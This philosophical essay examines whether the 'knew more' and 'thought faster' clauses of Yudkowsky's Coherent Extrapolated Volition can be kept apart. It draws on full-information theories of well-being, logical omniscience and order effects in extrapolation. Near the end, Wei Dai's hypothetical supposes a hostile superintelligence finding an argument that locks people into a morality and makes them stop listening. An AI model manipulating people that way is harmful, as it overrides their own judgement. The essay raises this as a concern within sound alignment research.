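Suppose a woman has agreed to an operation that will give her ten more years of good health, worth 100 to her, but also a painful fortnight, worth −10. Both outcomes are certain. If she weighs the two equally, the operation is worth 100 − 10 = 90 to her, and refusing it is worth 0. She then watches an accurate film of a surgeon performing the same operation. She already knew that the surgeon would cut her open and that it would hurt afterwards, but the pain now weighs on her twelve times as heavily as before. The operation now seems worth 100 − 120 = −20, so she refuses it.

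The film has told her almost nothing new about her prospects. She doesn't value health less than she did, and if someone asked her a year later why she refused, she might be unable to name any fact that justified it. Salience has changed her choice by distorting her reasoning, without altering her ends. She has also lost something she values at 90. Good's proof doesn't rule out this loss, because the film has changed more than her beliefs.

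Allan Gibbard criticises full-information accounts of rationality along these lines in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). The objection is difficult for Brandt because his test is causal. He asks which desires a person would have after a certain process, and the woman's new desire to avoid surgery could well survive however many times she watched the film. His requirement that the information have a specific effect doesn't exclude the film, since the film affects only her attitude to this operation, not all her desires at once.

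Banning vividness would be too simple a response. Most people would say that the smoker who visits the cancer ward and gives up smoking has finally understood something he only half grasped before. He and the woman both changed their plans after a bad outcome was made vivid, but he had previously given the outcome too little weight, while she now gives it too much. That judgement requires a standard for how much weight the outcome deserves. The best available standard is probably the person's own ends, considered calmly, which favour the operation for her and giving up cigarettes for him. But a defender who appeals to people's existing ends has returned to something like Hubin's view, on which facts only show people better means to what they already want.

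Even a single fact can have this effect, so telling people only a little does not prevent it. The diamond case is an exception because the new fact only gives Fred an obvious reason to switch boxes. A disturbing truth about the box, such as how its last owner died, might put him off taking it even if he knew the diamond was inside.

### Lives known only from the inside

Someone can tell Fred where the diamond is, but it may be impossible to tell him what it is like to bring up a child. If some facts can be learned only through experience, giving a person those facts requires having them live through the experience, which is a much larger intervention than telling them something.

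Sobel based his best-known objections on this point fifteen years before he defended idealization against Enoch. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable because a person can properly evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another in an unbiased way. In his later article, Sobel recalls the example of a first kiss. An informed self would have to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but after a few of them it could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never been kissed.

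An advisor therefore can't become informed by living a person's possible lives one after another, because the earlier lives would affect how the advisor experiences the later ones. Sobel thinks the most promising solution is amnesia. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on through them all. Then all the memories return together, and the advisor compares the lives.

He objects first that remembering a life is different from living it, especially if the person remembering it now has very different standards. An advisor who has lived one life as a devout monk and another as a gambler is neither man when the memories return. The advisor may remember that prayer once seemed to matter more than anything, yet be unable to recover what made it seem so. He also objects that the process might drive the advisor mad. We could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but a being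 who could remember thousands of incompatible lives without strain might be too unlike the original person to set a standard for that person's good.

The AI could instead give the advisor accurate reports of each life, including how content the person would be, what they would regret and how often they would wish they had chosen differently. Such reports would change the advisor's beliefs without changing the advisor's standards. People rely on similar reports when they choose a career or a city, and their choices often turn out well. But a defender who relies on reports has to deny Sobel's first claim, which implies that they leave out what the advisor needs. Reports are probably good enough for some comparisons and poor for others. For example, a person who has never cared for music can learn from a report that musicians are often happy, but will still have no sense of what they are happy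 about.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, such as what it is like to see colour. It is personally transformative if it changes their point of view, including what they care about most. Some experiences are both, and Paul's main examples are having a child and the fanciful case of becoming a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like before you become one. Vampires may all tell you that they love it, but they are judging it by vampires' preferences, not yours.

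An experience can change p and u together. Suppose that Anna, who has no children, rates her present life at 6 and life with a child at 4. If she had a child, she would rate life with the child at 9 and her old life at 3. An extrapolation that adds the experience of parenthood to her knowledge will conclude that she wants a child. But it is hard to say whether she has discovered how good parenthood is or has acquired a parent's desires. Someone else might rate life with a child lower after having one, and no observation of the external world would show which of them had learned the truth.

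Yudkowsky has responded to this kind of case with the example of heroin. An addicted version of him would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would prefer an extrapolation that uses his current values to evaluate possible future experiences, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might later acquire. The model of him would then include the fact that heroin causes craving, without acquiring the craving.

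This is a good answer for heroin, because his present values are a better guide than the addict's. It is less convincing for parenthood, because Anna's current values may reflect her ignorance of what it is like to love a child, and the purpose of informing her was to correct for ignorance. Letting her present values judge everything protects her from being changed by what she learns, but it also prevents her from learning some of what she might need to know. Yudkowsky grants that he has not solved how an extrapolation should take future selves into account without adopting their desires directly.

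The diamond case requires no experience, and Sobel's pineapple case requires only a bite of fruit, which is unlikely to change anyone much. The objection becomes serious when the missing experience is a whole way of life, or when the formula calls for everything there is to know about one's options. It also affects Sobel's later justification for adding information. He accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't give people an accurate impression of their options. He still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible accounts of well-being.

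### What the informed self must be able to feel

A fully informed person would need more than experience. Some facts are hard to grasp without the right emotional capacities, and a person who lacks them would have to acquire them first.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could see all their possible lives at once, including how each would feel to the one living it. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, explains why Rosati thinks this viewpoint would change anyone who reached it. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to empathize with them to understand the discomfort she causes. But if she lacks that empathy herself, it is unclear why her empathetic counterpart's wishes should matter to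 her. Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate wants it.

Suppose that Fred, unlike in Yudkowsky's story, doesn't want to be free of his hatred of Steve. The character clause then doesn't permit anyone to reduce it. But the knowledge clause, if it covers everything about the murder, includes what Steve's death would be like for Steve and his friends. If Fred can't understand that without feeling for them, an AI that fully informs him will have to give him that feeling, which may end his hatred. Applying the knowledge clause would then change his character in a way that the character clause doesn't authorize.

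New intellectual abilities raise the same question in a milder form. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self would like to spend the day on a hard mathematical problem, which is very little evidence of what would be a good day for the labourer. Learning mathematics belongs to the reasoning clause, but it has also given the informed self a new desire.

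Rosati goes further and argues that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. As Norlin explains, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between two ice creams doesn't require different tastes for each. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel's paper contains a related thought, that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone with one life has to decide what to give up, and their sense of what matters may depend on having to do so.

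Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible. He also points out that whether real people would care about their advisor's wishes is an empirical question. Loeb raises more practical doubts, arguing that learning enough would take many lifetimes and that a person's judgements would keep shifting as more information came in. A superintelligence could easily handle the quantity of information, but the judgements would still shift, because the changes come from the person whose judgement the AI is trying to predict. If Fred's view of a quiet life reverses after the thousandth fact and again after the ten-thousandth, a faster computer would only reveal the reversals sooner.

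Norlin notes that Rosati's objections apply only to accounts in which the person knows all there is to know about the options, and that Rosati might accept an account in which the person knows all that he or she is capable of knowing. Neither the diamond case nor the case of Ron's medicine requires new empathy. Brandt's theory is also less exposed to the objections than it might seem, because he restricted his patient to the evidence available at the time. But Loeb objects that this restriction implausibly makes what is good for a person depend on how far science has advanced. Someone with scurvy in 1600 needed fresh fruit, whatever the best doctors of 1600 believed. A defender of CEV can't easily accept the restriction either, because Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI so that it could use knowledge that people don't have.

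### What an advisor would want for someone else

Railton's advisor seems designed for this problem, since it doesn't have to pass on its own desires. For example, the learned version of the labourer can love theorems and still recommend that the labourer spend the day fishing.

Shemmer argues that the informed self, as advisor, needs some standard for turning its own desires into advice, and that Railton's theory doesn't provide one. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. He wants this for the sake of the path, so we can't infer anything from his desire about what is good for the neighbour. An informed self might similarly want the actual self to do something for reasons unrelated to the actual self's good. If it wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self, we should probably conclude that its wish is unkind, not that hard work is good for the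 actual self.

Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would help, but it would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at their well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. The advisor also can't simply leave out whatever the actual self wouldn't enjoy. In Shemmer's example, an informed self with a trained palate wants expensive wine for himself but sees that it would be wasted on the actual self. Judging that the wine would be wasted already relies on an idea of what is worth having.

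Shemmer himself suggests that the advisor may recommend only what it could justify, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. To show why this is needed, he imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. The informed self then wants the actual self to convert too, but the actual self, even on hearing this, has no good reason to do so. Learning led to the conversion without justifying it, and the advisor's goodwill offers no protection, since a sincere convert may urge conversion out of kindness. Shemmer thinks the best available interpretation of Railton's theory is one built on this constraint, but he argues that even this version conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

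The constraint seems useful for separating Yudkowsky's clauses. When new facts change what Fred wants, one can ask whether those facts would justify the change to someone who had not undergone it. A stranger can see why Fred should switch boxes, and may also see why the woman in the earlier example should go ahead with her operation, whatever she felt during the film. But if only people who have already converted can see a reason to convert, the conversion has changed more than their beliefs.

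Noggle (1999) writes in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. By Shemmer's account, Rosati accepts that an informed self can be quite different from the actual one and still have authority if its viewpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. For example, an inconsiderate woman who wonders why she keeps losing friends might listen to an empathetic version of herself, but one who is happy to lose them might not.

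Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information against another of Rosati's arguments. Rosati objects that the theory identifies people with their current motives, although people can have ideals that conflict with those motives and may wonder what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that ideals can count among a person's motives. This reply would help with Yudkowsky's original Fred, whose hope of becoming a being without hatred would give an unhateful advisor some standing with him. But that standing would come from Fred's wish about his own character rather than the advisor's superior knowledge, so the reply would not help with the Fred who has no such wish.

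### A procedure instead of a definition

These objections target philosophical theories of a person's good, and CEV has a different purpose. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson examined how far the objections also apply to CEV. They call the extrapolation of one individual's volition "personal CEV", and suppose that an AI would have to do at least part of it before it could combine the results for humanity. Philosophers such as Railton try to say what it is for something to be good for a person, so their theories have to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is meant to help an AI find out what is good for someone accurately enough to produce what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live", so it can tolerate some mistakes.

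Yudkowsky makes the same distinction with chess. Telling a programmer to make the computer play good moves is useless if "good" just means wise and well informed. Defining a good move as one that leads to a win against the opponent's best replies is more helpful. The computer can then search the possible continuations. It can't examine them all, but the definition gives the search something to approximate. Yudkowsky wants an equally workable specification for people's volitions.

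Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish an idealized person, who has some perfect quality such as knowing everything, from an extrapolated one, who has gone through a definite process. An extrapolated person need not be perfect, and the process can stop at any stage. CEV uses extrapolation, so it doesn't require anyone like Rosati's chameleon, who fully appreciates every possible life.

They illustrate their point with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates several versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions vote on the available choices and trade support with one another. In Anna's parliament, one member might have become a parent, another stayed childless, and a third had children late and regretted it.

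The parliament deals directly with an objection of Sobel's that Muehlhauser and Williamson call "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so the informed Anna of one year may disagree with the informed Anna of the next, and a theory of her good needs a way to decide which of them is right. In the parliament, both can have a vote. Each member lives only one life, so amnesia is unnecessary and Sobel's two complaints about it no longer apply. Comparing lives from the inside is still difficult, because no member has experienced all the alternatives. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this might be fatal to a definition of Anna's good but not to a procedure, provided the members together know enough to reach a reasonable decision. They admit that it might matter a great deal which versions become members, since most of a person's possible lives might have driven them mad. Creating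 the members at all may also be a moral problem, if the simulations are detailed enough to be conscious.

Another of Sobel's objections is harder to meet. An informed self who has become used to an extraordinarily rich life might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament doesn't clearly avoid this. Yudkowsky traces the problem to the way people judge gains and losses relative to their current position, with losses typically weighing 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. These judgements are inconsistent, so he thinks an extrapolation would have to replace them with evaluations of the outcomes themselves. The informed self would then no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. This may well work, but it changes how the person evaluates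 things, and that change doesn't come from learning facts about the person's life.

The objections about vividness also survive in part. If different ways of presenting the facts lead Anna to different choices, the AI can try many of them and count the variation in the results as spread. Where the results agree, the choice of presentation hardly matters. But agreement is weaker evidence when the presentations share a bias. If every vivid account of surgery frightens people in the same way, a parliament whose members have all seen such accounts may vote against a useful operation by a large majority. Adding members would not reduce this error, because it would not cancel out as random errors tend to.

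Muehlhauser and Williamson's defence also assumes that there is something for the procedure to get approximately right. If Anna has a good that doesn't depend on the parliament's vote, the parliament can be a useful but imperfect guide to it, like Enoch's watch. But Yudkowsky doesn't appeal to any right answer beyond people's extrapolated replies. The procedure may then roughly approximate the ideal extrapolation, but the ideal extrapolation itself can't be wrong, so someone still has to say which changes it includes. Rosati's question then applies to the ideal being approximated. For the Fred who wants to keep his hatred, even a perfect prediction of what he would want after gaining empathy wouldn't explain why he should accept that person's wishes as his own.

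## The view that knowing more cannot be cut off from thinking better

Even if the critics are wrong about desires and feelings, and new facts don't change what Fred cares about, the knowledge clause would still overlap with the reasoning clause. Fred could have worked out much of what he doesn't know, so telling him the answer leaves him with the belief he would have reached after more thought. On this view, adding to Fred's knowledge while holding his reasoning fixed requires first deciding which truths count as facts and which as conclusions.

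### Perfect and real reasoners

The two clauses look separate in the model that divides a person into beliefs, ends and a reasoning procedure, but the model treats the person as a perfect reasoner, who believes everything that follows from what he or she already believes. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. In the logic of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka set out in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), for example, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the person's information leaves open. The statement that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is true in every situation, so under this definition everyone always knows it. Probability theory similarly gives every truth of logic or arithmetic a probability of 1.

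A logically omniscient person gains nothing from more thinking, because he already knows everything that follows from the facts he has. If the person who wants the banana were like this, he would have seen the plan with three ropes and a teddy bear as soon as he knew what materials he had, and an extra week would not help him. He would not need to run computer programs either. *Could Anything Be Right?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Marcello Herreshoff's remark that "we never bother running a computer program unless we don't know the output", and a logically omniscient person who knew the program and its input would already know the output. For such a person the reasoning clause has no effect, and any improvement has to come from new facts.

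Unlike a perfect reasoner, a real person can be as surprised by a theorem as by the contents of a box. The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it first to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. I. J. Good, whose proof about free information assumes a perfect reasoner, later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities that change through thinking alone, as a chess player's do when he analyses a position without seeing anything new on the board. The philosopher Ian Hacking, also in 1967, proposed counting something as possible for a person if that person doesn't know it to be false. Under this proposal, learning a theorem rules out a possibility, just as looking into a box does.

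So the two clauses cannot be kept separate in either case. The reasoning clause adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, and someone can give a real reasoner the results of reasoning under the knowledge clause by stating a theorem as if it were a fact.

The overlap is largest under Arbital's version of the knowledge clause, which gives people everything the AI knows. They would know about the teddy bear without spending a week on it, so Yudkowsky's example of thinking faster would become an example of knowing more. And if the AI had worked out what Fred would want after all four improvements, the knowledge clause alone would give him the result of the other three.

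A commenter called Richard imagined a similar case in the discussion of *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on what moral words refer to. Yudkowsky identifies rightness with an enormous computation that nobody can write down. Richard supposed that a stone tablet listed the computation's output for every possible situation. Readers could not do the calculation themselves, so the tablet's contents would be a brute fact for them, like the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. Reading it would add to their knowledge, although everything on it would come from moral reasoning that someone else had done.

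However, a person can have an answer without being able to use it. A real person who received a billion theorems would still have to find the one that mattered. Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who has written about logical omniscience, emphasises that people can have information in one sense and still be unable to retrieve it when they need it. Fred would therefore still have to do some reasoning himself, however much he learned.

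### The locked box

Some choices need both knowledge and reasoning. For example, Fred can take 40 in cash or a locked box. He thinks the box has a 10 per cent chance of holding 100 and is otherwise empty. It actually holds 100. He has one try at the lock, and nobody else will open it for him. The combination is the two prime factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, but Fred can't work them out in the time he has.

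| What Fred has | Value of the box to him | What he takes | What he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | Almost nothing | Cash | 40 |
| The news that the box holds 100 | Almost nothing | Cash | 40 |
| The ability to factor 8,051 | 10 | Cash | 40 |
| Both | 100 | Box | 100 |

Together the two improvements gain Fred 60, but neither gains him anything alone. The whole gain therefore comes with whichever improvement is made second, whether that is telling him about the 100 or improving his arithmetic.

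In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group whose members need one another. Each member receives the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. Here each improvement adds 0 in one order and 60 in the other, so each gets (0 + 60) / 2 = 30. This shares out the 60 even-handedly, but Fred's knowledge never produced a separate 30. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about genes and environment in 1974. If two men lay bricks, one can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built.

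The clauses don't always depend on each other like this. Suppose the cash offer is only 5 and everything else stays the same. A Fred who can factor now takes the box even without the news, because a 10 per cent chance of 100 is worth more to him than 5, and he gets 100. A Fred who has the news but can't factor still takes the cash. The ability to factor is therefore worth 95 in either order, and the news is worth nothing. In some choices, then, only one clause makes a difference. The diamond story is another example, since Fred needs hardly any reasoning to act on what he learns. But these choices can't show that the clauses are separable in general.

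Suppose that, in the offer of 40, Fred knows about the 100 and someone hands him a slip of paper that reads "83 and 97". He opens the box. It is hard to say which clause was responsible. He has gained a true belief that he can check by multiplying, his existing wish for money explains his new choice, and he readily agrees with it. The diamond was a clear case for the knowledge clause for the same reasons. But with more time Fred could have found the factors himself, by dividing 8,051 by one prime after another until he reached 83 on the twenty-third try. The banana story illustrates extra time to work something out, so by that standard the slip belongs to the reasoning clause.

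A defender of the distinction could reply that the slip helps with only one box. If the next lock opens to the factors of 8,633, only the Fred who can factor will open it. Perhaps the reasoning clause supplies a general ability and the knowledge clause supplies particular answers. This difference is real as long as the slips are few. But a Fred with a slip for every lock he would ever meet would open the same boxes as a Fred who could factor, and knowing everything the AI knows would come close to having all those slips.

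### Contingent facts and logical facts

One could restrict the knowledge clause to contingent facts, meaning those that could have been otherwise. The box might have been empty, so its contents would belong to the knowledge clause. The prime factors of 8,051 could not have been different, so they would belong to the reasoning clause, even if Fred read them on a slip.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *The Meaning of Right*. You might learn that a child has survived an accident, which is an empirical fact. Or you might know all the facts of a complicated situation and still have to work out, perhaps through a difficult moral argument, that what happened was right. He calls this second discovery logical or computational. The distinction is clear enough for these two examples, and finding the factors of 8,051 is a discovery of the second kind.

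But it doesn't keep the factors from Fred. The locksmith might have written "83 and 97" in a notebook, and that would be a contingent fact, since he could have written something else. It is also contingent that a certain calculator shows those numbers on its screen. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker goes further and suggests that learning mathematics can be understood as learning contingent facts about what sentences mean. An AI trying to tell Fred every contingent fact but no mathematics would have to either withhold the contents of the notebook, the calculator's screen and every mathematics book, or share them and count what he learned as reasoning.

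Many useful facts also mix empirical and logical truths. Yudkowsky describes a simple planning machine that traces back from outcomes in which a child lives to the actions that lead to them. If jumping in the air is one of those actions, he says, that is partly an empirical truth about how the world works and partly a logical truth about what the tracing procedure would output. The same is true of the fact that a particular medicine cures Ron's pneumonia. It is a contingent fact, but doctors discovered it by calculating from what they had observed in patients. If Ron had read all the patients' records without doing the calculations, telling him which medicine works would save him some thinking.

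A person can similarly have every clue that the diamond is in box B without having put the clues together. The diamond's location is contingent, but this person needs no new evidence to work it out. Separating contingent truths from necessary ones therefore does not remove the overlap, because it depends on what the particular person could already infer.

### Facts and arguments

Arbital separates knowledge of "declarative facts and expected outcomes" from the consideration of arguments. This suggests a different dividing line, based on what the person has to do. Fred can simply accept a fact, but he has to follow and judge the steps of an argument. The slip of paper would then belong to the knowledge clause, and a demonstration that 83 divides 8,051 to the reasoning clause.

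The distinction between knowing more and thinking better fits ordinary speech, and it separates things that matter in moral disagreements. Someone can tell Fred that revenge tends to lead to more revenge, but Fred has to think through whether this should make him give up his own. However, people can also know about arguments. In the discussion of *The Meaning of Right*, a reader asked whether a petty thief's extrapolated volition would really be that he shouldn't have the reader's iPod. Yudkowsky answered that one should at least imagine the thief after he had read everything in the Library of Congress, including everything ever written about morality. The thief would learn a vast number of facts about what books contain, and he would also have considered many arguments, because it is hard to read and understand an argument without considering it at all.

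Instead of having the thief read a certain book, the AI could truthfully tell him that it contains an argument that would persuade him to give up stealing. This kind of report is enough for the lock, since the numbers work whether or not Fred understands why, but it probably isn't enough for stealing. The thief might believe the report and avoid the book. If he did give up stealing because of the report, he would be deferring to a prediction about himself rather than being moved by the argument. So a bare fact can leave out something that an argument provides, but this distinction applies better to morals than to mathematics.

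Whether a text gives someone a reason also depends on the reasoner. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that what counts as an argument is itself part of the computation that a person uses to judge right and wrong. Two people may therefore read the same page, and one may find a reason where the other finds only a report of somebody's opinion. An argument can also change the standard by which a person judges later arguments. *Could Anything Be Right?* gives the example of a scientist who has learned from Karl Popper what evidence is, and then meets mathematical proofs in favour of a Bayesian account, on which evidence is whatever should raise or lower a probability. The scientist may change his definition of evidence. If he does, the proofs have both given him a new belief and changed how he reasons about everything else.

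Facts can replace only some reasoning, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. In his dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts it but still won't draw the conclusion, and the list of premises grows without end. Fred likewise has to reason from "the diamond is in box B" and "I want the diamond" to asking for box B, and no added fact can replace that step. He has to reason at least a little to use any conclusion the AI gives him.

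### A fixed budget of thought

The remaining option is to control how much the person thinks instead of sorting truths. One gives Fred a fixed amount of thinking time and compares what he wants with and without a new fact. To test the reasoning clause, one keeps the facts the same and gives him more time. This method does not assume that Fred is logically omniscient, and it treats his limits as part of the experiment.

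*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016), provides some mathematics for reasoners of this kind. It describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method works like a stock market in which each statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the statement's probability that day. A theorem-prover announces new results over time. The traders are computer programs that must finish each day's calculations reasonably quickly. The market counts as a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

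Garrabrant and his colleagues prove that a computer program can run such a market, and that the price of every provable statement approaches 1. If the traders can find no pattern in a sequence of remote digits of π, the price of the claim that the next digit is a 7 settles near 0.1 until someone calculates the digit. A sensible person with no time to do Savage's calculation would bet the same way.

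A reasoner like this works day by day, so it is easy to vary what it knows separately from how long it thinks. One can run two copies for ten days, give one of them an extra fact at the start, and compare their prices on the tenth day. Or one can give both copies the same facts and compare one's prices on the tenth day with the other's on the twentieth. A defender of the knowledge clause could define that clause's effect as the difference in the first comparison.

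But the answer would depend on how much time Fred had that day. Suppose he needs half a minute for each division, so that finding the factors takes him about twelve minutes. Telling him that the box holds 100 gains him nothing if he has five minutes, but it gains him 60 if he has fifteen. No fact about Fred makes either time limit the correct one, and Yudkowsky's formula doesn't mention a limit.

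Computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are, doesn't remove the need to choose an arbitrary number of minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), that it can help explain why we credit people with some consequences of their beliefs and not others. It captures the difference between finding factors and checking them, since no one knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factor very long numbers, while multiplying the factors together is easy. But the theory describes how the work grows as the numbers get longer, so we can't use it to decide whether 8,051 is too hard for Fred. Similarly, most of the guarantees for logical inductors describe what happens eventually, so two logical inductors can assign very different probabilities on the tenth day.

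A budget also needs a rule about hints. Suppose someone tells Fred that 8,051 is 90² − 7². Since a² − b² always factors into (a − b)(a + b), he can find the factors, 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, in seconds. This one fact saves him some twenty divisions. A logical inductor doesn't solve this problem, because one can add observations to its stock of announced truths in the same way as theorems.

Facts also influence what people think about. A Fred who believes the box is probably empty has little reason to spend twelve minutes on the lock, even if he has them to spare. Once he learns about the 100, he has a good reason. One could make both Freds work on the lock, but then neither would be using his time as he normally would.

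Even so, a fixed budget is the most useful of these boundaries because it leads to an answerable question: what difference does this fact make to a person who has this long to think, with or without hints? The answer may not hold for another budget, but this hardly matters for a choice like the diamond, where almost any budget gives the same result.

### What counts as thinking better

More time is only one way to improve someone's reasoning, since "thought faster" also covers thinking smarter. Yudkowsky's measure of distance can help us judge how wary to be of a smarter Fred's wishes, but not which smarter Fred to consult.

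Fred gets 83 and 97 for the lock whether he does his twenty-three divisions faster or becomes clever enough to notice the two squares. Any sound method gives the same factors, and multiplication confirms them. But when different methods lead to different answers and nothing like multiplication can check them, someone has to choose the method.

Yudkowsky's remarks on the word "think" support this view. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he criticises a view he held when he was younger, that he knew nothing about morality but that a superintelligence with no built-in values would work out what was right. He says the difficulty "lies in the word *think*", because thinking means running some specific computation. The instruction to think about morality has no content unless the AI already has a computation that it considers more likely to help than a Ouija board, and some idea of how to read the result.

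Yudkowsky was writing about an empty mind, but Fred already has ways of judging arguments, so the natural instruction is to run those for longer. *The Meaning of Right* similarly describes people who argue about morality as comparing their guesses at what they would believe if they "knew all empirical facts and had a million years to think about it". But no human brain has ever worked for that long. Fred's would presumably run out of memory, and he might go mad from boredom long before the end. One of Yudkowsky's readers, TGGP, objected that an endless supply of arguments would probably make the human brain go badly wrong. He added that a brain with unlimited memory might cope, but it would be a different computer. Any change that keeps Fred thinking also alters how he thinks, so well before the million years are up, "Fred's own reasoning, for longer" no longer fully describes the process.

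It is also uncertain how far thinking alone would take anyone. Yudkowsky says that if he were building the AI, he would want it to bridge gaps like the one between Archimedes and the modern world. He calls it an interesting question whether Archimedes could cross that gap "alone in a spacesuit and thinking". If Archimedes couldn't, he would need other people, experience or new facts, and more thinking wouldn't replace them.

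### Marcello's objection

A reader called Marcello, presumably Herreshoff, raised a harder problem in the same discussion. Yudkowsky had described people's present values as an approximation to the ones they would have after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent that extrapolation is coherent. Marcello saw no reason to expect it to be coherent, even for one person. People's mood and the order in which they heard the arguments could influence which arguments they came to trust. Parts of the brain sometimes compete to settle a moral dilemma, he wrote, and which one wins may depend on whether the person has just had a cup of coffee.

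A toy model can reproduce the effect of order. Give Fred an opinion that starts at 0, where positive numbers favour a quiet life and negative numbers an adventurous one. One argument adds 2, but he accepts it only if his opinion is 0 or above. Another subtracts 2, and he accepts it only if his opinion is 0 or below. If he hears the argument for quiet first, he moves to 2, rejects the argument for adventure and stays at 2. If he hears the argument for adventure first, he ends at −2. The two Freds have heard the same arguments and may know all the same facts, and repeating the arguments won't bring their opinions closer. Marcello would say that Fred has two basins of attraction, meaning two ranges of opinion that he stays in once he enters them. Marcello also asked what to do if there were none, so that a person's opinions never settled.

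A perfect reasoner doesn't have this problem, because someone who updates probabilities by the standard rule reaches the same final beliefs in whatever order the evidence comes in. Marcello anticipated the proposal to convert Fred into such a reasoner before extrapolating him, and thought that rebuilding a human mind as an ideal Bayesian would itself "require a ton of moral judgments". In the toy model, the rebuilder would have to decide how much weight each argument deserves, and the actual Fred gives each of them full weight in one mood and none in another.

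The order of the improvements therefore matters more in Marcello's case, where it changes what Fred finally wants, than it did with the locked box. With the box, Fred ended up with 100 whichever improvement came first, and only the division of credit was in doubt.

Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI ought to "act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't". He has since explained that he never meant "coherent" in the proposal's name as a prediction that extrapolated wishes would agree. In the toy model, the AI would leave Fred free to choose between quiet and adventure, but would prevent him from being turned into paperclips if both Freds would hate that. This is a sensible rule for avoiding harm, and it agrees with the 2004 instruction not to guess when there is too much spread. However, Yudkowsky concedes by this reply that argument may not lead a person to any single place,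 and he gives no estimate of how much would be left for the AI to do.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about such questions, asked why Yudkowsky expected any coherence. He argued that very few possible computations give the same answer whatever the order of their inputs, and he thought there was plenty of evidence that human morality isn't one of them. He also imagined a hostile superintelligence looking for an argument that would make you adopt some morality and then stop listening to further arguments. If it could do this to you, it could perhaps do it to somebody else with a different morality. His first point is weaker than it looks, because human minds are not a random sample of possible computations. The second is stronger, because a single such argument would be enough to make the result of extrapolating over all arguments depend on which one came first.

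Someone, probably Yudkowsky, then asked whether Wei Dai thought the endpoints would be scattered everywhere, with no clusters. Wei Dai said yes, or else that there might be clusters with no moral importance. Human minds were not designed to hear every possible argument, so the conclusion that most orders of argument lead to could be an accident, and perhaps a horrifying one, such as voluntary human extinction. Agreement among many simulated Freds would then reflect the weaknesses of human brains, just as a large majority against surgery might only reflect the fear caused by vivid films of it.

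Another commenter asked whether "not act" is a meaningful option for an AI so powerful that it has no rivals. Such an AI could prevent almost anything, so whatever happens after it stands aside happens with its permission. According to Arbital, if an extrapolation seems incoherent everywhere, even about whether people would want to be eaten by a paperclip maximizer, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should think again. That may well be right, but the designers would then be judging a method partly by whether they found its results believable.

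About a decade later, one reader accepted Marcello's point but didn't think it was fatal. He imagined a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living comfortably together and telling an AI what to do once a large majority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different futures, but he would consider a random choice among such versions a pretty good outcome, and much better than paperclips. This lowers the standard from finding what people would want to finding something they would be glad to have, and order may matter much less by that standard.

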